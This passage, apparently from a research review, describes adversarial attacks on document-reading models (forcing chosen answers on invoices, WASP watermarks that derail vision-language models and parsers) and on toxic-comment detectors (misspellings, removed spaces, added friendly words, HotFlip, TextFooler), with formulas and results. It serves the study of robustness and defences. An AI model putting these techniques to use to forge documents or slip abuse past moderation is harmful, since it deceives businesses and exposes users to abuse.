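| 10% of characters replaced, boxes unchanged | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 34.5 |
| Random boxes, pixels and text together | 28.9 | 13.2 | 23.4 | 35.4 |
| Optimised boxes, pixels and text together | 29.2 | 18.4 | 28.2 | n/a |

Moving the bounding boxes reduces performance most on forms, where position shows which value belongs to which label. It has almost no effect on DocVQA, where wrong characters cause nearly all of the drop in performance.

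Optimisation helps most when the attacker can change very little. With a minimum overlap of 0.9, optimised boxes lowered LayoutLMv3's score on forms by 6.5 points, compared with 0.5 for random ones. But when the researchers moved the pixels on the forms along with the boxes, random shifts did slightly more harm than optimised ones (16.2 points against 13.2).

The results also vary widely between models. With all three kinds of change combined, boxes optimised against LayoutLMv3 lowered the older LayoutLMv2's score on forms by 55.5 points, but ERNIE-Layout's by only 6.7. Random boxes in the same combination lowered LayoutLMv2's score by 40.8 points, so most of its loss did not come from optimisation. Models that receive the words and boxes without the image lost between 0.8 and 7.9 points.

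The boxes-only attack would be hard for a forger to carry out because it changes only the coordinates that the OCR program passes to the model, not the page or the text. A forger who can only submit a page would first have to make the OCR program misplace its boxes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much these models depend on accurate positions than of what an outsider could do to them. It also measures only how much performance drops, since the attack didn't try to make the model extract a particular false value.

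### Choosing the answer to a known question

In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tried to control the answers of Donut and Pix2Struct. They assume that the attacker has access to the model's internals and knows the exact question. An attacker might know the question if a company asks the same one about every invoice. As in the 2018 attack on Tesseract, the attacker searches for small pixel changes that make the model more likely to output a chosen string.

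Both models resize and rescale the page before reading it, which can destroy a faint perturbation. The researchers therefore rebuilt these steps so they could calculate the effect of every pixel in the original file. They saved each altered page as an ordinary image and tested it on an unmodified copy of the model.

For Donut they also needed a new objective, because the usual loss stopped improving before the model gave the chosen answer. At each position t in the answer, the model gives every token a score. Write z_t(y_t) for the score of the token the attacker wants and max z_t for the highest score at that position. The new loss over an answer of T tokens is

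L = (1/T) Σ_t [max z_t − z_t(y_t)]

A target token that already has the highest score at its position adds nothing to the loss. Suppose the target is "No Answer", which is two tokens. If "No" already has the highest score, and "Answer" scores 3 where the top token scores 8, the loss is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, and the search works only on reducing the gap at the second token.

The test set had 1,000 invoices with five questions each. When the attack targeted one answer, Pix2Struct gave the attacker's chosen answer on nearly 100% of the invoices, with no pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. Donut did so on just under 80%, with a limit of 32 levels. The researchers then confined larger changes to a square in the bottom right corner, about where a stamp might go. Pix2Struct still gave the chosen answer almost every time, but Donut did so less than 20% of the time. The answers to the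 other questions mostly stayed the same, which would help a forger because an invoice with one wrong field attracts less attention than one with five.

The attack's success rate against Pix2Struct fell gradually with each additional answer that had to match the attacker's target exactly. Against Donut, it was close to zero once two answers had to match.

The chosen answers were fixed phrases such as "No Answer", "Unclear" and "Retry". Pintore and colleagues write that the method extends readily to any string, including a false amount, but these tests don't include one. The model did return the exact words the attacker chose, which demonstrates control over its answers. In an accounts department, though, an answer of "Unclear" would only delay the payment.

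They also tried an untargeted version, which they call Denial of Answer. A single step of the search was often enough to produce a wrong answer, but success is easy to achieve because one wrong character counts. The formula for the success rate also does not exclude questions that the model had already answered wrongly, and on the clean invoices the two models' average answer similarity was only 51% and 41%. An attack on several questions at once did not spread to other questions about the same page, although the researchers had hoped it would.

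Donut and Pix2Struct have fewer than 300 million parameters each and predate 2025, so the attack success rates against them don't show how vulnerable current models are. The next study attacked models more than twenty times larger and did not require the attacker to know what question the model would be asked.

### A watermark that disrupts the whole page

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, hid their changes in a watermark, as attackers of single-line recognisers had done in 2020. They call the method WASP. It repeats the word "confidential" diagonally across the page in translucent grey, so that the strokes cover about 8% of the area. The position and shape of the letters then stay fixed, and the attack may alter only the pixels inside them:

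x′ = x_w + M · δ, with no change in δ larger than 0.5

Here x_w is the page with an ordinary watermark, M is 1 inside the strokes and 0 elsewhere, and δ holds the changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The program also clips values to that scale. The limit is loose enough to allow changes that a person can see, so the attack relies on the watermark to disguise them. In a sample of 200 pages, the typical change within the strokes was 0.12 for one model and 0.20 for the other.

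The attack does not use a question or an answer. A vision-language model first converts the page into a long list of vectors, each representing mainly one small area, and the part of the model that writes the answer works from those. WASP tries to make each vector as unlike its clean counterpart as possible. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each pair of a clean vector z_i and an attacked vector z′_i, the penalty is

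ℓ_i = max(0, cos(z_i, z′_i))

so the attack stops working on a vector once the similarity reaches zero.

Simply averaging these penalties has a drawback. Take an invented page with 90 vectors for blank background, already down to a similarity of 0.1, and 10 for a block of text, still at 0.7. The average is 0.16, which looks nearly finished, yet the text has survived and the model could still answer from it. Han and colleagues therefore put the vectors into R groups, take the average penalty s_r of each group, and combine the groups like this:

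L = (1/β) log[(1/R) Σ_r exp(β s_r)]

With β = 10, the paper's setting, the invented page scores 0.63. In the next step, the text group gets about 400 times (e⁶) the weight of the background group, so the search focuses on the part of the page the model can still read. On Qwen2.5-VL, this weighting raised the success rate from 87.6% with plain averaging to 96.8%. On InternVL2.5, the gain was only about two percentage points.

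The program makes 250 rounds of changes and keeps the version with the lowest total loss, which includes small penalties for large or rough changes. On average this took about 17 minutes a page for Qwen and 8 for InternVL. The attacker then uses the same altered page for every question.

### What the controls rule out

Han and colleagues used 1,285 pages and 5,349 questions from DocVQA. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean page, 5,081 for Qwen2.5-VL and 4,919 for InternVL2.5. A language model judged the answers on the attacked pages. A wrong value, an irrelevant reply or no answer counted as a successful attack, but a partly right answer did not.

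| What is on the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| Random changes in the same strokes | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| WASP | 96.81% | 71.93% |

The first row shows how much harm a plain watermark does. It covers exactly the same pixels as WASP, so letters hidden behind the strokes can't explain the gap between 4% and 97%. The second row shows whether any disturbance of this size would confuse the models. The random changes had the same typical size as WASP's and stayed inside the same strokes, but did no more harm than the plain watermark on InternVL and barely more on Qwen. That leaves the pattern of WASP's changes as the cause.

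In a second experiment, on 200 pages, the researchers placed the watermark mainly on blank areas, with about 95% of its strokes outside any text, table or figure. Qwen did even worse than before, losing 99% of its initially correct answers, against 1.65% with random changes in the same places. InternVL lost 22%, compared with 64% when the watermark lay mainly near text. A likely reason, which Han and colleagues propose but have not tested, is that Qwen processes the page as one grid whose parts influence each other, while InternVL first encodes separate tiles and a thumbnail, which keeps damage to a blank tile away from the text.

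Qwen had answered slightly more questions exactly right than InternVL on clean pages (86.5% against 85.4%), so that accuracy would have been a poor guide to which model was more robust. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ordinary visual damage across 18 systems, where higher accuracy on clean images did not necessarily go with greater robustness.

WASP makes answers worse but doesn't let the attacker choose them. In one example, Qwen answered "100,000,000 pounds" when the correct figure was 26,761. That error could do real damage in a report, but an attacker could not count on getting it or anything like it. The 96.81% figure also combines false values, which may go undetected, with missing and irrelevant answers, which a clerk would probably notice.

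### Whether people can still read the page

Fifteen volunteers each looked at 200 pages, some clean and others with an ordinary or adversarial watermark. They said whether all the original text, numbers and symbols were readable. The volunteers could zoom in and had no time limit, and no one saw two versions of the same page. Each kind of page received 750 ratings.

The volunteers called the text fully readable in 99.2% of ratings for clean pages and 98.4% for pages with ordinary watermarks. The figures for pages made to attack Qwen and InternVL were 97.9% and 97.6%. The watermark word was legible nearly as often on the attack pages as on ordinary watermarked pages.

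This is good evidence that the attack leaves the page usable, but the volunteers only gave their opinion. They did not type out the text, so the test would miss a digit that someone confidently misread. They also weren't asked whether the watermark looked suspicious, and a careful clerk might wonder why the grey letters are mottled even if the page is perfectly readable.

### Other models and other image sizes

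Han and colleagues also tested whether the altered pages fool other models. The success rates below again cover only questions that the model being tested had answered correctly on the clean page.

| Made for | Given to | Ordinary watermark | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL (8B) | InternVL (2B) | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA with Mistral | LLaVA with Vicuna | 24.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen (7B) | Qwen (3B) | 6.1% | 17.1% |
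| Qwen (7B) | InternVL (8B) | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| InternVL (8B) | Qwen (7B) | 5.2% | 11.4% |

The attack transfers well between some related models but hardly at all between families. Even models in the same family don't always share the weakness, as the two Qwen models show. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore need luck, but less if many companies build on the same few open models.

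The attack's success also depends on image size. When Han and colleagues shrank some pages so that the longer side was at most 1,280 pixels, WASP's success rate against Qwen fell from 97.6% to 16.6%. An ordinary watermark spoiled 9.1% of answers at that size. InternVL was still wrong 48.9% of the time. Optimising the watermark for several sizes at once raised the rate on the shrunken pages to 32.9% for Qwen and 63.9% for InternVL. The researchers conclude that resizing alone is not a sufficient defence. That is fair for InternVL, but for Qwen a routine change of size removed most of the effect, and a real attacker may not know what size the system uses.

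The two main targets date from 2024 and 2025, and the study includes no closed commercial model. WASP needs access to the image encoder's internals, so it mainly concerns organisations that run an open model on documents from outside.

### When the model loses track of the layout

Document parsers turn a page into structured text, with headings, tables and formulas in the right order. One of them, MinerU2.5, first locates regions of text, tables and other content in a reduced view of the page and labels each by type. It then cuts out each region and reads it at higher resolution, using a method that depends on the label.

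Han and colleagues used WASP to attack the first stage and ran the complete parser on 1,651 pages. They scored the text by edit distance, scaled from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (nothing matches). Clean pages scored 0.055, pages with an ordinary watermark 0.064, and pages with WASP 0.839. The parser returned nothing for one page of calculus.

The researchers took a sample of 200 pages and combined the layout decisions from one version of each page with the image from another to find out which stage had failed.

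| Layout decisions from | Image to read from | Text edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | Attacked page | 0.847 |
| Clean page | Attacked page | 0.072 |
| Attacked page | Clean page | 0.843 |

The parser could read the attacked image almost as well as a clean one when it had the right regions, but even a clean image did not help when the regions were wrong. The altered watermark had left the parser with no regions on 37 of the 200 pages and had reduced the share of real content that the regions covered from 90% to 41% on average. Most of the text was therefore missing because it lay outside the regions the parser read.

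The swap shows which stage is weak against this attack, but not that the second stage is robust, because the attack didn't target it. To produce a false figure in the output instead of a gap, an attacker would have to leave the layout intact and attack the reading of that region.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Document Parsers Break?* that much simpler marks can also make parsers misread a page's layout. They drew small marks that interfered with lines or blocks of text, without using the parsers' internals, and compared them with blank patches of almost equal area. A thin mark can make a parser skip a line and join the lines above and below it. The resulting sentence may read smoothly even though part of its content is missing.

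The marks affected about 0.11% of the page. When a language model answered questions from the output of one parser, a version of MinerU with a separate layout detector, the marks lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 63.5% to 56.2%. Blank patches lowered it only to 63.1%. With the other parser, PP-StructureV3, the marks lowered the share by 5.5 points and the patches by 0.5. The researchers also tested PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a parser built on a vision-language model, on 80 pages. The marks again damaged the structure more than blank patches did, but the effect on answers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

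These marks are far less destructive than WASP, but they need no optimisation, and a stray pen stroke or a fold in the paper might have a similar effect by accident. They also show that the number of altered pixels is a poor measure of an attack on a document, because the same area of ink can be harmless in one place and remove a line in another.

### When the attacker sees only the transcription

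WASP uses the model's internals, which a customer of an online OCR service can't access. Sun and colleagues studied this harder case in August 2026. They attacked DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page of thousands of text tokens into a few hundred image vectors and writes out the text from those. The model's weights are public, but the researchers used only the text it returned.

For an untargeted attack, their loss L is the similarity between the new transcription and the original one, so lower is better. At each step the program draws four random noise patterns, u₁ to u₄. It reads the page once with each pattern added and once with it subtracted, and estimates the best direction of change as

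g = (1/4) Σ_i [L(x′ + h·u_i) − L(x′ − h·u_i)] / (2h) · u_i

where h sets the strength of the noise. If adding a pattern lowers the similarity and subtracting it doesn't, the program moves the page towards that pattern. A step takes eight test readings and one to check the result, so 20 steps and a first reading of the clean page come to 181 queries.

The method gets very little information from each query. The system saves every image as a JPEG before reading it, which may erase faint noise. If both readings then return the same text, the difference is zero and the program gets no information about that pattern.

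With changes limited to 8 brightness levels per pixel, none of the nine completed English pages met the 0.05 similarity threshold. The targeted attacks on Chinese pages did not change the transcription. On a demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151 but never included the requested phrase.

The transcription of another demonstration page was much worse. The altered image looked close to the original, but the transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated a passage many times and then printed parts of its instructions. If all 7,775 original characters had still matched, the extra length would have lowered the similarity only to 0.44. It fell to 0.057, which implies that only about 1,000 matched. Even so, this page would have narrowly failed the threshold, and the researchers had already excluded it from the formal test.

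A targeted attack had to meet an even stricter criterion, reducing the loss to 5% of its starting value. Suppose the attacker wants to change 4 characters on a page of 1,000. The original transcription is already 99.6% similar to the target, so the loss starts at 0.004 and must fall to 0.0002. One wrong character anywhere on the page leaves the loss at 0.001, so only a perfect copy of the target page would pass. A forger who succeeded in changing those four characters might not mind a misplaced comma elsewhere.

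One page is enough for this pilot to establish that DeepSeek-OCR can fall into a repetition loop on an image that looks nearly normal. It can't show how often this happens, or even that the search caused it. The researchers had not yet had the model read the clean pages repeatedly to see how much its output varies by itself, nor tried random noise, blur or JPEG compression alone. Those comparisons make the WASP result convincing. Without them, the pilot can't rule out that ordinary noise also sets off the loop.

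Nine failures are also weak evidence of safety. An attack that worked on 28% of all pages would still fail on all nine randomly chosen pages about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to this method, with this threshold and number of queries. Sun and colleagues did not run an attack with access to the model's internals, so the pilot cannot show how much of the failure is due to the model and how much to the attacker's limited access. They make no general claim of success.

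Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, give some idea of what a larger effort might achieve. They wanted to make university assignments that students can read but software can't transcribe. One part of their study also used only the returned text, but it often needed thousands of queries and allowed changes of up to 64 brightness levels, eight times the pilot's limit. Their strongest attack altered selected lines. When GOT-OCR2, a vision-language model for documents, read those lines on their own, its character error rate rose from about 20% at the smallest limit to 58% at the largest.

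GOT-OCR2's error rate on the whole page was only 1.7% at the largest limit. Salaun and colleagues suggest that the model used the rest of the page to make up for the damaged lines. That may be right, but most lines on the page were untouched, so the average would have been low in any case. The whole-page error rates of two conventional OCR programs also rose by less than two percentage points between the smallest limit and the largest.

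The researchers also found a way to spoil a transcription without querying the model. A combination of visible stripes, wider spacing and uneven ink raised Tesseract's character error rate on the assignments from 2.3% to 100%. The effect on GOT-OCR2 was less predictable. Its error rate rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, but it made fewer errors on some of the altered assignments than on the clean ones. None of these attacks tried to make a model return particular words, so the failed attempts on DeepSeek-OCR are the only evidence here on whether an attacker who sees only the text output can control what a model returns.

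## Misspellings and added words in toxic-comment detection

On 23 February 2017, Google's technology incubator Jigsaw opened a public demonstration of Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. Four days later, engineers at the University of Washington posted a paper showing that small spelling changes could lower its scores. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 84% to one of the demonstration's own examples, which ended with "you're an idiot". When the engineers changed "idiot" to "idiiot", the score fell to 20%. This attack required only typing variations into a web page, whereas the attacks on page images required calculation.

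Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested only nine phrases, all from the Perspective website's examples on climate change, Brexit and the US election. They doubled or swapped letters in the abusive words, or put dots or spaces inside them, and the toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. But they kept trying changes until one worked, so their nine successes out of nine don't measure the attack's success rate. Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings, so an attacker had to look for a spelling that worked. A spelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others too, so an attacker could build up a dictionary of them.

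The same paper documents the opposite error. Perspective gave "you're not an idiot" a score of 73%, far higher than the insult with an extra letter, and the negated versions of all nine phrases scored between 65% and 84%. This suggests that the service relied heavily on particular words and much less on how the sentence used them. Nine years later, *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) used the same nine sentences to test ways of correcting the negation error. Perspective is now due to close, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses.

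### Removing the evidence or outweighing it

Misspelling an insult or adding friendly words can get an abusive comment past a classifier, but the two methods exploit different weaknesses. For example, a hypothetical classifier might score an insult +3, each friendly word −1 and any unknown word 0, and flag comments that total 2 or more. If it doesn't recognise a misspelled insult, that word scores 0 and the comment isn't flagged. If the insult is spelled correctly, adding two friendly words lowers the total from 3 to 1, so the comment isn't flagged either.

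| Comment | Total | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | 3 | Yes |
| You are an idiiot | 0 | No |
| You are an idiot, thanks, friend | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | No |

The classifier finds no abuse in the second comment because "idiiot" is not on its list. It still detects the insult in the third, but the friendly words outweigh it. A spelling checker would restore the second comment's score to 3 but would not help with the third. Using the highest word score instead of the total would flag the third comment but not the second, so a site needs both fixes to stop both tricks.

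A classifier that works on characters keeps some of the evidence when a word is misspelled. Suppose it uses every run of three letters. "Idiot" contains "idi", "dio" and "iot", and "idiiot" still contains the first and last. If each of these runs added 1 to the toxicity score, the misspelling would lower the insult's score only from 3 to 2, and the classifier would still flag the comment. Working on characters doesn't protect against added friendly words, because their runs of letters can lower the comment's score.

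### Seven detectors and six changes

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested these weaknesses on seven hate speech detectors that they rebuilt from earlier research. Two worked on characters and five on words. They altered the hateful comments in each test set in six ways. Four were adding typos, replacing letters with digits, inserting spaces into words, and removing the spaces between words. The other two were appending harmless words, each from a different list.

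The table gives F1 scores for four of the changes. These scores are for the hateful class and on a scale from 0 to 1, unlike the earlier F1 scores for forms and receipts.

| Detector and training data | Unaltered | Typos | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Character-based neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
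| Word-based CNN+GRU network, tweets (set 1) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Word-based CNN+GRU network, tweets (set 2) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Word-based CNN+GRU network, tweets (set 3) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Word-based LSTM network, tweets (set 2) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word-based regression, tweets (set 1, three labels) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

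Removing the spaces defeated every word-based detector. These detectors split comments into words at the spaces, so they treated a comment without spaces as one long word, absent from their training data. People can still read such comments with a little effort. The two character-based detectors lost only the letter sequences that included a space, and their scores fell by about a quarter. When the researchers also removed all spaces from the training and test comments, these detectors scored 0.74 and 0.72 however an attacker spaced the words. This defence doesn't work for word-based detectors because they need the spaces.

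The comparison is not entirely fair, since both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and all five word-based ones on tweets. The Wikipedia comments were also about four times as long on average. Some of the difference in the typo column may therefore come from the data. The result for removed spaces is more convincing because it follows from how the two designs process text.

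Added words seriously weakened both kinds of detector. Gröndahl and colleagues explain that a classifier labels a comment by which class the whole text resembles more (prevalence), when it should label it by whether the text contains anything hateful (presence). One hateful sentence makes a comment hateful, however many pleasant sentences follow it. The exception in the table, the word-based regression, supports this explanation. It had three labels, and most of its training tweets were offensive but not hateful. Everyday words were not typical of that large class, so adding them hardly changed the model's score.

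The researchers then exploited both weaknesses at once by removing the spaces and adding the word "love". *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT, gives the example of "I hate you" written as "Ihateyou love". A word-based detector receives this as one unknown word and one friendly word. F1 fell to 0.01 or less for all five word-based detectors and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the character-based ones.

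They also retested Perspective on the nine phrases from 2017. Google had largely fixed the published misspellings by then. The "idiiot" phrase, which had scored 20%, now scored 94%, and only one of the nine misspelled phrases scored below 50%. But the underlying weaknesses remained. With the spaces removed and "love" added, all nine scored between 15% and 37%, below the 40% cutoff under which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic.

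### Poor results without any attack

Several detectors failed on unaltered comments from datasets they had not been trained on. Gröndahl and colleagues tested each of the six two-label detectors on the others' test sets. The detectors' F1, averaged over both classes, was between 0.70 and 0.86 on their own data and between 0.11 and 0.51 on the other datasets. The designs all performed about equally well when retrained on the new data, so the training data mattered more than the design.

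Differences in labeling may explain part of this gap. One dataset labeled personal attacks, another racism and sexism, and a third hostility to refugees and Muslims, so a detector could correctly apply the definition it was trained on and still be marked wrong on another dataset. Even so, a site that installs a detector trained elsewhere would face the same mismatch. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review, cites a study in which detectors trained on Wikipedia comments lost 40–53% of their F1 on messages between software developers.

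Unknown words can also make a detector look better than it is. One of the seven seemed unusually good at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones, labelling 89% of the merely offensive ones as not hateful. But its vocabulary lacked over 40% of the words in an average tweet from that test, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless comments. Misspellings exploit the same association, which happened to give the right answer in this test.

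### Training a model to choose the letters

Hosseini and colleagues looked for effective misspellings by hand, but in *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to find them. They first built their own toxicity classifier from 160,000 Wikipedia comments and attacked it with HotFlip, a white-box method that changes one character at a time.

The classifier represents each position in the comment as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the character that is there and a 0 for every other character. Replacing character a with character b at position i turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. If L is the classifier's loss for the correct label, the estimated effect of the replacement is

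gain = ∂L/∂x_(i,b) − ∂L/∂x_(i,a)

The first term estimates how much the loss would rise if b were more strongly present at that position, and the second does the same for a. If they are 0.8 and 0.1, subtracting the second from the first gives an estimated increase in loss of 0.7. A single calculation gives these values for every position and character, so an attacker can compare all possible replacements at once. The estimate is inexact because the formula assumes tiny changes, while replacing a character changes it completely.

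HotFlip has to repeat this search for each new comment. Gil and colleagues therefore recorded the replacements it made in thousands of toxic comments and trained a second network to predict the position and new character of the next one. This network needed about five replacements per comment to fool their classifier, and fewer than two for the 85% of comments that did not mostly repeat the same profanities. Random replacement needed 56 on average, so the network had learned which letters mattered. The versions of HotFlip that also needed about five replacements took 19 to 39 times as long as the network.

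The researchers then used the network against Perspective, whose internals they could not see. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, then sent the results to Perspective. The network did not use Perspective's scores to choose its changes, so this tested whether the attack would transfer from one classifier to another. The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments were no longer labeled toxic.

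That 42% includes comments whose new Perspective scores were "uncertain". Gil and colleagues counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and everything in between as uncertain. A site that sent uncertain comments to a moderator would still have caught some of them. The average score of 0.67 is just below the 0.7 threshold, so a site with a lower threshold would have missed fewer comments.

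To check whether people still found the altered comments toxic, the researchers showed 150 sentences to five annotators, none of whom saw both versions of the same sentence. The annotators called 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered sentences did not come from the version of the attacking network used on Perspective, but from one that generally needed more replacements (8.6 on average against five), so the comments sent to Perspective were probably at least as readable. The annotators judged only whether a sentence was toxic, not whether it kept its original meaning.

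### Correcting the spelling first

Correcting the spelling before scoring a comment is an obvious defence. Hosseini and colleagues suggested it but warned that it could cause more false alarms. Gröndahl and colleagues tried an ordinary spelling checker on the typos they had introduced. The checker raised the LSTM detector's F1 from 0.40 to 0.67, close to the detector's 0.70 on unaltered comments. For the detector trained on the third set of tweets, F1 rose only from 0.23 to 0.43, well short of its original 0.69.

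*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) describes a more specialised filter. It searches each comment for disguised versions of words on a list of toxic terms, allowing for substituted symbols, repeated letters and punctuation or spaces inside a word. It replaces any match with the plain spelling, then passes the comment to Perspective.

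The test used 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website, with 1,000 disguised versions of each at a moderate level of distortion and 1,000 at a heavy one. Without the filter, the average toxicity score fell to around 0.5 or lower for 18 comments at the moderate level and 22 at the heavy one. With the filter, the average stayed within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the moderate level and 20 at the heavy one. The largest remaining drop was 0.26. Filtering roughly doubled the processing time.

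This is good evidence that software can recover a disguised word when that word is on its list of toxic terms. But the researchers built the list from the same 24 comments, by scoring each word separately and keeping those above 50%. The list therefore contained the right insults from the start, whereas the operators of a real site would have to guess which ones users will disguise. The tests also left out swapped letters, although Hosseini and colleagues had already used them against Perspective.

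Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano also did not run the disguise filter on innocent comments, so they could not measure the false alarms that Hosseini and colleagues had warned about. For example, a filter that ignores spaces inside words would find "idiot" in "She said iota is the ninth Greek letter", because "said iota" contains those five letters in a row once the space is removed. A stricter filter would avoid this mistake but miss more disguises. The right balance depends on how many innocent comments a site receives for each abusive one, which can't be estimated from 24 toxic comments.

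A second filter handled negated insults by deleting the whole negated phrase. It turned "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots" into "If they voted for Hilary they are", which lowered the toxicity score from 86% to 25%. But Perspective was no longer scoring what the person had written. Neither filter deals with added harmless words, since those are already spelled correctly.

### Whether newer models still fail

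The detectors in these studies have since been replaced, but later work found the same weakness in newer ones. In a bachelor's thesis, Wunderlin (2022) repeated Gröndahl and colleagues' set-up with two German models and found that the models had improved but were still strongly affected by simple changes. *NoisyHate* (Ye and Le, 2023) collected misspellings written by real users on social platforms and found them still effective against Perspective and classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

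Large language models have learned from far more text, including many misspellings. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested whether several of them could give the standard form of unconventional spellings. Most models got every word right, and only one small model scored below 90%. This ability removes much of the original problem, since a model that knows "idiiot" means "idiot" can still use the word as evidence of toxicity. But the instructions told the models that each word was a spelling variant. A moderation model has to notice the variant within a whole comment, and the writer may have chosen the spelling to avoid detection.

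*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) tested nine large language models on toxic Chinese text with eight kinds of alteration. In one setting, OpenAI's o3-mini detected 91.8% of the unaltered texts and an average of 70.1% of the altered ones. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 81.3% to 72.6%. It detected 79.5% of texts with shuffled characters, but only 49.0% of texts with characters replaced by others that sound the same. Chinese has no exact equivalent of a doubled letter, so these figures don't carry over directly to English. Still, changing how a word is written could make models from 2024 and early 2025 miss a large share of the toxic texts they would otherwise detect.

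Other results suggest that misspelling has become one of the less effective ways to evade detection. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) altered words in twenty false statements about COVID-19, starting with the most important, and asked seven language models whether each statement contained misinformation. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements when about half the words were misspelled, but missed 80% when code words replaced about 40% of the words. Code words also made the statements much harder to understand, at least for the models, which Fillies and colleagues used to test whether the meaning was still clear. These results may not apply to short insults, which may depend on a single word, whereas a model can often recognise misinformation from the rest of the sentence.

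Services built for moderation have improved more slowly than these spelling results might suggest. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) found OpenAI's newer moderation model only slightly more robust than its predecessor to automated hate campaigns that use adversarial attacks. That result covers the campaigns in general, not misspellings alone. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. The services often relied on words such as the names of groups to predict hate speech. They missed hateful messages that avoided such words and flagged replies that argued against hate, much as Perspective had flagged "you're not an idiot" in 2017.

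Harmless text around the abuse also remains a problem. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) visually embedded abusive messages in innocent text. Thirteen current moderation systems detected under 1% of these messages, although people recognised over 86% of them.

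## Word substitutions, and whether they keep the meaning

A spelling checker can correct "idiiot", but it won't change a correctly spelled synonym. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a film review that complains of characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". When they changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", a neural network that had classified the review as negative classified it as positive. A person would still read it as a complaint, though a slightly oddly worded one.

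To find such replacements, an attacker has to search among whole words, because a word, like a letter, can't be changed by degrees. A sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 20,000 allow about 400,000 single replacements and 76 billion pairs, nearly all of which produce nonsense. Attackers therefore usually rank the words by how much they affect the classifier's output, propose replacements for the most important ones, and keep those that pass some test of meaning and grammar.

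### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the white-box method that Gil and colleagues later used on single characters, and also applied it to whole words. Inside the classifier, each word is a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise if each of those numbers rose. The estimate is then

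change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · gradient

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two words, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the current word is at (1, 0). A candidate at (0.9, 0.6) differs from it by (−0.1, 0.6), so the estimate is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8, which means this replacement would make the classifier more confident of the correct label. A candidate at (1.4, −0.3) differs by (0.4, −0.3), so the estimate is 0.8 + 0.3 = +1.1, and the attacker tries this second candidate.

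As with characters, one calculation estimates the effect of every possible word replacement, but the attacker still has to run the classifier on the new text to confirm the result.

The formula doesn't account for meaning, so it might well suggest replacing "good" with "bad", and the classifier's changed answer would then be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore accepted a replacement only if the two words had similar embeddings and were the same part of speech. They also ruled out replacing function words such as "the", or swapping one form of a word for another.

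With these limits, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful examples with one or two replacements, or 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, the reviewer calls "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier call the review positive, although the reviewer was praising only the title. The character version of HotFlip made a news classifier mislabel 98% of texts. The two tests used different models and allowed different amounts of change, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had expected attacks that replace words to be harder. A new word often changes the meaning of a text, while readers can usually still understand one with a few wrong letters.

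### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues developed, works without the gradient. It is a black-box attack that needs the classifier's confidence scores. To measure how much a word w matters, it deletes the word and checks how far the score for the correct label falls:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

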